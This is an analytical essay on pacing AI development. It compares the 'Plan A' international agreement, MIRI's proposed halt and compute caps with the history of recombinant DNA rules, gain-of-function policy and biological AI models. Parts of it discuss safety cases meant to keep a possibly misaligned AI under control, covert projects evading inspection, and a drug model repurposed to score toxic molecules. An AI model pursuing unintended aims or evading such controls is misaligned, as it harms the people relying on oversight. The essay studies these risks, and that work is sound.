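| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models in those data centres, and both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate |
| Mid-2030s | The ceiling stops at about the level of top human experts |
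| About 2040 | Governments give AI the final say over a few critical matters, such as nuclear weapons, and then allow superintelligence |

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) said when they launched the plan that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the story, describes how the first stage would work in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Only a few companies design or make advanced chips, so the two governments could tell them to supply only licensed customers. Inspectors would find most existing chips in very large data centres and trace the rest through sales records. Equipment to monitor what the chips are doing would take another year or two to develop.

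Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, a rule the plan calls total research transparency. Model weights and customers' conversations would stay private. With the methods public, any company that could buy computing power could build a competitive model, and in the story dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Plan A opens both the use of models and the methods for training them early, and allows development up to the ceiling.

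Most of the gains in capability would come from more computing power, because governments can guard chips but not a published algorithm. Extra chips would also let companies reach the ceiling with safer, less efficient methods, such as a large model that writes out its reasoning in plain words instead of a smaller one that reasons in numbers nobody can read. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026) calls this kind of extra cost a "safety tax". A company racing its competitors cannot accept much of it.

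### What has to be shown before a rise

The test for raising the ceiling changes over time. Until the mid-2030s, a developer's safety case mainly has to show that people could control the model even if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend. It does not have to prove that the model's aims are good. According to Plan A, careful developers could meet this test for systems about as capable as top human experts, but not for superintelligence, so the plan puts the long pause between the two.

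During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AIs would work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the intended aims. Alexander writes that governments would have to be very certain that the AIs were fully aligned before giving them any final say, and that allowing superintelligence would also require an alignment method that provably works for systems far more capable than people. If researchers have not found one by 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely.

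The plan is less specific about who decides whether a developer has passed. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while they are in use. Safety cases depend on testing a model before its release, so a model that gained new abilities afterwards would undermine them. Chinese regulators are content with the method, but American regulators are alarmed. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and after bargaining and threats on both sides, both countries ban it. In general, governments in the story ban a training practice everywhere when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

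The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that this is hardly a procedure. It argues that agreements normally narrow what the parties can dispute, and that no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle disagreements. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt something better. He added that even muddling through case by case, with research done openly, would improve on the current situation.

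He may be right about the present situation, but a ceiling that rises in steps needs a rule for what happens when the parties disagree. If either country can block a rise, disagreement leaves the ceiling where it is. In the 2031 episode, by contrast, the new method seems to be allowed until both leaders agree to ban it. Companies could then raise capability under a fixed ceiling on computing power by inventing new methods faster than the two leaders could agree to ban them.

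### Reasons not to wait

Many people who fear superintelligence would prefer a longer delay, but Plan A expects the agreement to decay first. It estimates a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, or about 7 per cent a year if the risk is constant. Alexander cites the American and Russian nuclear arms treaties, which lasted a few decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026.

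A government could also hide some of its chips. Alexander gives the group's estimate that inspectors would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to become decisive. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a lower median estimate for a well-run Chinese project, about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. It still puts the risk that a secret project would overtake the agreement or force the other parties to hurry at roughly 20 per cent.

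These percentages become less acceptable as the number of chips grows. Suppose the agreement would still work if a hidden project had 1.5 per cent of the chips that exist in 2029. Once the world has 100 times as much computing power, the same project would need only 0.015 per cent of the total, so inspectors would have to account for 99.985 per cent of it to rule the project out.

Hardware and algorithms would also keep improving, until a few easily hidden computers might be enough to train a dangerous model. Preventing that might require intrusive policing or a general slowdown of technology. The world would also still face the risk of pandemics and nuclear war, which well-aligned AI might help to prevent.

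The authors therefore want to use the time for research with the strongest AI they can safely run. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent after a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50 per cent after a ten-year slowdown enforced only by crude limits on computing power, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. Kokotajlo estimates a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

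### Mutually assured compute destruction

The chips built under the agreement would become dangerous if it collapsed. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the other's new chips, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the rival country. If the agreement broke down, the Americans leaving Mongolia would wreck their own data centres so that China could not seize them, and China would do the same in Canada. Both countries would then fall back on reserves of chips kept in "cold storage", sized roughly in proportion to what each had before the agreement.

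The idea resembles the "mutual assured AI malfunction" of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who expected countries to sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. In Plan A, the two sides would agree in advance on the means of destruction and place the data centres where destroying them would not necessarily start a war.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* works out how much depends on this deterrent. The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. According to the AI Futures Project, every tenfold increase in computing power would make such an explosion about five times faster. Under the plan, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If an explosion would have taken a year with the chips of 2030, the later ones would go as follows:

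| Agreement fails in | Computing power relative to 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 5 × 5 = 25 | about 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 | about 14 hours |

Inspectors who took three days to confirm a violation would probably be fast enough in 2033 but far too slow in 2040. A violator could also start using algorithms that the governments had banned but that were widely known.

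Forethought is most worried that a government would decide not to retaliate. As with nuclear weapons, the threat of retaliation would discourage China from destroying American data centres, since it would lose its own. But to stop a rival rebuilding quickly, a government would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, which by the late 2030s could mean most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia's lobbying got the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying an economy. It suggests letting highly reliable AI systems retaliate automatically. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's industry before anyone had checked it.

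False alarms are a serious possibility, because a violation might be hard to recognise. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the signal for a forbidden training run might be a disputed judgement by experts. A government might also trigger the destruction of chips for some other reason. For example, China could gain by destroying both countries' chips if its economy came to depend on them less than America's did.

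Forethought proposes instead to freeze the number of chips and raise capability slowly through better software. It admits that software leaks more easily to secret projects and that capability gained from more chips is probably safer. But governments that start with software can still switch to building chips, whereas switching the other way would mean demolishing data centres and factories. Other things being equal, a stage that is easier to undo is preferable, so this seems a good reason to try software first, at least until someone has shown that inspectors can detect cheating within days.

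### Would the two governments agree?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the bargain is implausible. The terms that would attract Beijing, access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, would lead Washington to reject the agreement. If the agreement instead preserved an American lead, China would regard it as containment. Forethought shares part of this concern, because if the agreement broke down, China would keep what it had learned even if it lost its new chips.

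The plan's authors expect China to accept it because China is behind in AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that Chinese leaders would see it as a mortal threat, especially as China leads in batteries, robots and much else that AI would need. The plan's supporters replied that whichever country is losing has more reason to want an agreement, so if China caught up, America might become the keener party. That makes an agreement more likely at any given time, but perhaps less stable, because the country that wanted it could change its mind after catching up.

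Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), collects many more objections of this kind, including one that Canadian voters would never let China build thousands of data centres on their land. He does not endorse the plan, but he also does not think such objections settle much. Treaties often look impossible until a crisis makes governments want them, and in January 2020 almost nobody expected the lockdowns and emergency payments that followed within months. A crisis could lead the two governments to sign, but they would still have to keep the agreement through three or four American presidential elections.

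### Published methods and secret projects

Inspectors in the monitored data centres would not see someone elsewhere develop a training method that needs much less computing power. If the savings were large enough, a hidden project with few chips could overtake the monitored companies. The plan's supporters reply that it tries to slow research on algorithms, and that most improvements so far have worked only with large amounts of computing power. They also expect publication to weaken the motive for such research, because a company gains little from a discovery that its competitors can copy at once. A discovery that works with little computing power is still possible, even if rare, and it would be the kind most useful to a secret project.

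Publishing research would make that project's work easier. The author of *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates what three degrees of openness would give away, and what the outside world would learn in exchange:

| Policy | Share of AI progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information available to the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Publish training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
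| Let isolated auditors read everything and publish agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
| Let isolated auditors send out little more than a yes or no | 7% | 0% |

These are one person's estimates, but they show why he prefers publication. Moving from full publication to filtered reports would cut the leak by about a third and the public's information by more than half. He concedes that companies would have little reason to pay for safety research that competitors could use for free, and suggests subsidies or temporary patents. A government could later stop the publication of new methods but could not withdraw the old ones, so this part of the opening would be permanent, as it was with the American reactor research declassified in the 1950s.

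Other critics worry that governments could in principle read much of what people and businesses ask their AI systems, because almost all AI use would pass through monitored data centres. The plan guarantees that nobody keeps records of use on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, which is only a small amount of computing. It also bans more advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid the monitoring by running one on their own computers. One of the authors answered that the plan would still work without that ban and with much more private use. If so, it would be sensible to drop the ban and extend the guarantee, since the ban and the narrow guarantee both increase opposition to a plan that already has little support.

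### If superintelligence is not close

Many of Plan A's opponents do not believe its forecast. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he was "not sure where to start", and the technologist Ramez Naam argued that diminishing returns make a runaway intelligence explosion improbable. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon but accepts that anyone who doesn't should oppose the plan, because it has real drawbacks.

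Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure who is right and suggests that the two camps agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. If enough of them occurred within a set period, the sceptics would become more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who could make such a promise binding, since people have already ignored warning signs that once seemed obvious. Some triggers might also come too late, because 25 per cent unemployment would mean companies were already using very capable AI throughout the economy.

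### The dispute over safety cases

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's own blog published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), which argues against a popular way of deciding when AI may advance. Under this approach, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, or else halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

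His first objection is that the rule considers only the dangers of deployment, although a thief could steal a model or the recipe for it before the company deployed anything, and that waiting for a safety case to fail is like braking only at the edge of a cliff. His second is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement without a principled basis while companies pressed them to approve, and they would approve dangerous models. He adds that slowing down now shows other companies and countries that a company is serious, which promising to stop later does not.

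The objection about deployment matters less when an exclusive project is deciding what others may build, because the project could demand the safety case before training starts. The objection about judgement applies fully. GAO kept finding the official analyses for exported computers inadequate, even though computers were far easier to assess than AI systems. Plan A faces the same difficulty because it relies on safety cases throughout the early 2030s. Westover's argument is about the present, and he wants researchers to develop a proper science of risk assessment. But Plan A would need that science in only a few years, when the ceiling is first raised.

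### Shifting compute away from capability research

For now, Westover favours simpler restrictions on research. For example, companies might have to wait six months before using a new model to develop AI, or devote less computing power to such work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean, who also co-wrote Plan A, explain how the limit on computing power could work.

Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on capability research, 19 per cent on serving customers and 4 per cent on other research, such as safety. A cap on capability research would move most of that 64 per cent to the other uses. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence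 explosion by about a year, which they consider too short to solve the main problems but long enough to negotiate something more durable.

The auditors could enforce such a cap without judging whether any model was safe, and governments could raise it in steps, say from 15 to 25 per cent. Governments would still have to decide what counts as capability research, and Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition. A cap expressed as a share also loosens as companies add chips. Once the company in their example had about 4.3 times as many chips, 15 per cent of them would support as much capability research as 64 per cent did before. At the growth rate Plan A assumes for the early 2030s, roughly fivefold a year, the company would reach that point in about eleven months. One of Westover's options avoids this by fixing the allowance at 10 per cent of what companies were spending at the end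 of 2026.

### MIRI's conditions for lifting a halt

MIRI would stop development first and resume it much later, if at all. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people had developed and put in place proper safeguards. MIRI's conditions for lifting the halt include an alignment field with a record of success over several years.

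A safety case can be persuasive and still wrong, as the case for denatured nuclear fuel was in 1946. A track record built over years would give such errors time to come to light. But researchers under a halt could build that record only on fairly weak models, and success with those may not carry over to stronger ones. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* imagines a long pause before 2017, when researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and argues that much of the safety work done during the pause would have been useless afterwards.

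Nate Soares, MIRI's president, doubts that expert-level AIs would solve the problem for Plan A. He expects people working with them to converge on wrong answers and to push ahead when the honest conclusion would be to back off. Even so, he calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He thinks trying it might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to shut development down.

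## Recombinant DNA: relaxing research limits by class of experiment

MIRI wants years of success in alignment research before anyone lifts a halt on AI. Molecular biologists moved faster after they paused some of their own experiments in 1974. Within seven months they agreed to resume most of those experiments under strict rules, and over the next seven years they relaxed the rules one class of experiment at a time.

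The experiments used recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. A researcher cuts open a plasmid (a small loop of bacterial DNA), inserts a gene from another species and puts the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the new gene every time it divides. Bacteria engineered this way can make human insulin. Scientists worried that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire a gene for a poison, or part of a tumour virus, and spread outside the laboratory.

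In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that looked riskiest. These included giving bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal tumour viruses. In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, California, and recommended going ahead with most recombinant DNA work, with precautions matched to the suspected danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

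### Two kinds of containment

Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the four levels of physical containment set by the guidelines. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some procedures, and air flowed only inwards in a P3 laboratory. Scientists at P4 worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets.

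Biological containment, the newer idea, meant using organisms that would struggle to survive if they escaped. Most researchers already used K-12, a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories since 1922 and did badly in the human gut. Using it with approved plasmids or viruses counted as level EK1. For EK2, scientists weakened the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. No more than one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to preserve the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions. EK3 required further tests to confirm this.

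Each class of experiment required minimum levels of physical (P) and biological (EK) containment, and scientists could sometimes use a stricter level of one to make up for a weaker level of the other. Most work with DNA from monkeys, apes or people, for instance, required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. NIH banned a few classes, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, making bacteria produce potent toxins, and releasing modified organisms into the environment.

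NIH could impose these rules only on institutions that took its money. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies said they would comply voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house.

The rules were out of date almost immediately. Within six months, Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, thought they needed revision. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he partly blames the molecular biologists who had drafted them without enough advice from experts on infection. NIH had also failed to include a procedure for changing the rules, so they barely changed for two and a half years while officials held hearings and defended lawsuits.

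### Falmouth and the polyoma experiments

In June 1977 infection specialists met molecular biologists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about E. coli K-12. Volunteers who had swallowed the strain had not become lasting carriers, and researchers had tried and failed to make it cause disease by giving it genes from disease-causing bacteria. The experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Some participants later complained that summaries of the meeting had overlooked the risk that K-12 might pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria.

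Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, designed a more direct test. They and their colleagues inserted the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice and can cause tumours, into a weakened K-12 strain. They fed the live bacteria to some mice, injected them into others, and checked the animals' blood for signs of polyoma infection. They worked under P4 conditions in case the fears were right.

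Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA in a plasmid infected none of the mice that received them. The team also put polyoma DNA into phage, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Phage with two copies joined end to end could infect mice by injection, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself. Most scientists found these results reassuring, because putting the virus into bacteria had made it much less infectious. Two critics, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, replied in 1979 that the positive results mattered more, because they showed that a virus could reach an animal by a new route.

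Opponents sued to block the experiment in May 1977, and a court did not reject their request until March 1978. The team published its first results in March 1979, two months after NIH's first big relaxation took effect. NIH did not propose a formal programme of risk experiments until that April. The first relaxation therefore depended mainly on expert judgement and older studies, while the direct tests supported later relaxations.

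### The relaxations

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments; the least hazardous classes exempt; exceptions to the bans possible case by case; a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many K-12 experiments; most of their researchers had to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for more host organisms; less notification |
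| July 1981 | Research with K-12 and a few other hosts exempt |
| April 1982 | The remaining bans replaced by review before the experiment; guidelines still compulsory for institutions with NIH money |

About 80 per cent of studies used *E. coli* K-12 (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*), so the 1981 exemption covered most of the field's work. Five years earlier, some of the same experiments had required a P4 laboratory.

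Under a procedure added in 1978, anyone could propose a change, and NIH published it for comment at least 30 days before its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee discussed it in public and voted. The NIH director then made the decision until June 1981, when the head of NIH's infectious disease institute took over that role. NIH made changes this way about every three months. The committee began with 14 scientists and grew to 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Local committees, which did more and more of the reviewing, had to include at least two people from outside the institution.

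The committee did not approve everything scientists asked for. In April 1981 David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary, with no penalties, while keeping the bans on certain experiments. Johnson records that the committee's own version, published that December, dropped the bans and kept only warnings about toxins and drug resistance. Susan Gottesman, who chaired a working group on the revision, offered an alternative that kept the rules compulsory and required prior review of certain experiments. The committee chose her version in February 1982 by 17 votes to 3.

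Replacing a ban with case-by-case review did not guarantee that an experiment could go ahead. In 1983 NIH approved a University of California plan to spray potato plants with bacteria modified to reduce frost damage. Opponents sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the test because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. The scientists ran it in 1987.

### Commercial pressure

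Critics distrusted NIH as a regulator from the start. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* recounts that the biochemist Erwin Chargaff was among the scientists who warned against giving NIH the job. NIH funded the research it regulated, and the scientists on its committee worked in the field.

The historian Susan Wright later argued that commercial competition drove much of the relaxation, and the timing gives her argument some support. Genentech, founded in 1976 to exploit the new methods, helped make human insulin in bacteria in 1978. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent living organisms, and Genentech sold shares to the public a few months later. K-12 research became exempt the following summer. NIH had meanwhile granted drug companies' requests to grow modified bacteria in batches larger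 than the 10-litre limit. Scientists on both sides of the debate also knew that competitors in Europe might face looser rules.

But the Falmouth meeting took place before most of this money arrived, and its main conclusion has held up. Talbot, himself an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without demonstrating any actual hazard. In the four decades since, no one has traced an epidemic to a recombinant laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Commercial pressure probably sped up the loosening of the rules, but there is little sign that this was a mistake.

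A clean record is limited evidence of safety. If *n* similar and independent experiments cause no harm, the risk per experiment is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A million harmless experiments would therefore put the risk below about 3 in a million. But this works only if someone would have noticed the harm. The record is also weak evidence about experiments that were still banned or that took place under stronger containment. Lowering containment in steps dealt with part of this difficulty, because each step produced a record under the weaker precautions.

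### Making pathogens more dangerous

Some experiments are risky because the result they aim for is itself dangerous. In 2011, teams under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air, to learn which mutations might start a human pandemic. US government biosecurity advisers first asked two journals to leave out the methods, but changed their minds after seeing revised papers. Both papers appeared in 2012. Such work is often called gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen new abilities.

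In October 2014, after safety failures involving anthrax and H5N1 at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for gain-of-function studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them.

Officials used the pause to commission a study of risks and benefits, but no study could settle the risk of these viruses as the Falmouth meeting had settled the risk of K-12. Marc Lipsitch of Harvard and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins had estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that his laboratory would start one less than once in billions of years. Scientists would need about 30,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic to rule out an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 from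 experience alone, and causing a pandemic would be an unacceptable way to learn the risk.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review. Before funding a project likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, the health department had to consider, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would answer the same question. The department reviewed only three projects in the first few years. Such research may have been rare, but agencies also decided which projects to send for review, and critics thought they sent too few.

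The Covid pandemic, and the unresolved dispute over whether the virus came from a laboratory, made the subject far more political. The Biden administration wrote a broader review policy that was due to start in May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime.

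### The policy of July 2026

The new rules arrived more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment or immunity, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct one. Another is creating "mirror" organisms, which are built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

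A single independent body will review borderline projects, but only to confirm that they fall outside the prohibition. The 2017 review could approve a dangerous experiment if its benefits were large enough. The new review is not formally allowed to do this, although according to a footnote officials should weigh potential benefits for medical countermeasures. Researchers must declare in writing whether their project might qualify, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. A researcher or institution that makes a false declaration can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. An AI project that licensed outside developers could check the developers' descriptions of their training runs in a similar way.

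Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, said the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Of the 40 projects the government paused in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some studied antibodies. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safer facilities instead of banning work that helps prevent disease.

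The policy gave agencies 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance to research institutions, although another passage gives them 180. In late November *Immediate*, a Harvard Medical School page of regulatory updates, still listed the flagged projects as paused until NIH set its own requirements. By then, scientists had waited about eighteen months to learn whether they could continue.

### Closing again after publication

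The restriction can reduce the risk of an accident in the laboratories it covers, because a virus can't escape if nobody makes it. This benefit lasts as long as the restriction does and doesn't depend on secrecy. The American rules also apply to some foreign laboratories, including Fouchier's when it has used NIH money.

Research limits do much less against deliberate misuse. The ferret papers are still available, and the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus has been public since 2005, when American government scientists rebuilt the virus from it. A ban on funding can prevent the next such paper, but a foreign government or a well-equipped private laboratory can still use those already published. U.S. government policy only strongly encourages equivalent oversight of privately funded work outside institutions that take federal money, and it states that stopping all such work would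 take a new law. The policy also does not restrict purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved, so most work on AI models for biology can continue.

Reimposing restrictions on AI could not recall published methods or weights either, but it might still be worthwhile if officials feared the next generation of models rather than existing ones.

### How far the comparison goes

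NIH restricted how scientists could do certain recombinant DNA experiments, but no single body ever had an exclusive right to the technology. Thousands of laboratories kept working within the limits and producing evidence. An exclusive AI project would have only its own experience to learn from until it let others in. Outsiders would also find it harder to check the project, since one organisation would control both the technology and most of the evidence about it.

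Biologists could also deliberately weaken their organisms. A bacterium that dies in sunlight gives some protection even when someone makes a mistake, but a stolen AI model works as well on the thief's computers as on the developer's. Most laboratories also used the same strain, K-12, so a finding about it applied to most of the field at once, whereas AI developers keep changing what they build.

The guidelines restricted a technique, but its use was only a rough guide to danger, much as training compute is for AI. They covered harmless bacteria with one added gene but not unmodified deadly microbes. In August 2026, fifty years after the first version, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with rules that would cover biohazards in general, including natural pathogens, and set lighter requirements for low-risk work.

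## Biological AI: opening narrow systems before general ones

Proposals to open narrow AI before general AI also judge danger by a rough measure, the number of kinds of task a system can do. A model that only predicts the shapes of proteins can speed up medical research, but it cannot make plans or copy itself to another computer. Governments would get many of AI's benefits with little risk of losing control of it. In biology, however, people misusing such a model is a more serious concern than loss of control.

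### Three versions of the idea

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC, their exclusive project, start with systems for specific scientific tasks. It might extend AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, or look for a cure for cancer. Its staff would check the results for safety and then share them with every member state. Sharing them would cost almost nothing and would give states a reason to join. MAGIC would move on to general systems only after it had automated research in narrow fields and judged its systems safe enough.

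Under this plan, MAGIC would release results, such as a new drug, before it released any model. Results are easier to check than models, since regulators already know how to test a drug. Releasing a drug also does not give patients the ability to design others.

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would let outsiders build narrow systems even during a halt. It permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and materials science, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive abilities. The agreement's technical body could also exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles from the training limits. An exempt project might train a model above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or expect approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The head of the technical body would have to consider the activity safe, and either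 the United States or China could veto the exemption.

The rule on research covers work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. A model that designs poisons does neither, so the rule would not cover it. Inspectors could pause a training run if the model showed worrying abilities, but they would monitor only runs above 10^22 FLOP, and some useful biological models need far less compute.

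The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed a finer scale, with three properties. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long or complex tasks without much human oversight. It is strong in generality if it can do many things that nobody specifically trained it to do, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. The rules tighten as a system combines more of these:

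| Strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| Two | Registration with the national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
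| Any system above 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP a second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the limit | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the limit |

Under Aguirre's scheme, AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, so its developer could have trained it without telling anyone. The same would apply to a model with an expert's knowledge of dangerous viruses. Aguirre saw this problem and suggested in a footnote that an expert virology system should go in a higher tier, even if it is narrow and cannot act by itself. This exception should be part of the main rule, because without it the most hazardous narrow systems would face the same requirements as harmless ones.

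### Useful and hazardous models

Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model can be hazardous without being general. They worked for a small American drug company whose model normally steered its designs away from toxic molecules. They reversed that aim for a conference on chemical and biological threats. In under six hours, the model produced about 40,000 candidates that it scored as highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of them. Predicted scores can be wrong, and anyone who wanted to use such a molecule would still have to make it. But the model was under its users' control throughout and did exactly what they asked.

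Such models also have real benefits, which makes a general ban unattractive. In May 2026 Biohub, the research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released models of protein structure and sequence and a map of 6.8 billion proteins. Biohub told reporters that the system could reduce years of protein research to hours or days, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026).

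Some developers have tried to keep the benefits of biological models and remove the hazard by leaving some data out of training. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on genomes from all domains of life. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and found that the model performed poorly on them. But they published the weights, so they cannot control what others train the model on later.

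Later research suggests that leaving out data is a weak safeguard once the weights are public. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) examined a related family of models, including one trained without viral sequences. That model still separated viral proteins from cellular proteins, so it had indirectly learned something relevant to them. Early results also indicate that further training can narrow the gap left by the missing data. Neither finding means that these models could help someone make a dangerous virus, but a project that relied on missing data to make a model safe would have good reason not to release the weights.

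In September 2025, Samuel King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that Evo genome models had designed complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. Such phages might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot. They do not infect people, and designing a virus that does may be much harder. Still, a regulator who had classed genome models as harmless analytical tools would have had to reconsider that classification.

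Other developers restrict who may use a model or a tool built on it. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes using Evo 2 defensively, to search mixed genetic samples for signs of danger. Its authors keep their code and data private and will consider requests from "appropriate individuals" after a review. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for the company's life-sciences model. A research team can judge a few requests informally, but an international project would need published criteria and an appeals process for rejected scientists.

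### General models that design proteins

Opening narrow systems first also assumes that general systems cannot already do the same work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, undermines that assumption. The company's general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, without using a specialised biology model to generate the designs.

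OpenAI tested this with a protein company called Onava. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the results:

| Task | Tested | Bound to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Design small proteins that attach to one of five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| Redesign the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesign fragments of five antibodies used as medicines | 272 | 179 (66%) |

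The redesign tasks were easier because the starting proteins already bound to their targets. The 10.9 per cent for new proteins is lower than the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, although the comparison is rough because the experiments were separate. Specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test in GPT-6.2's task, so the laboratory result came from a general model and several narrow ones working together.

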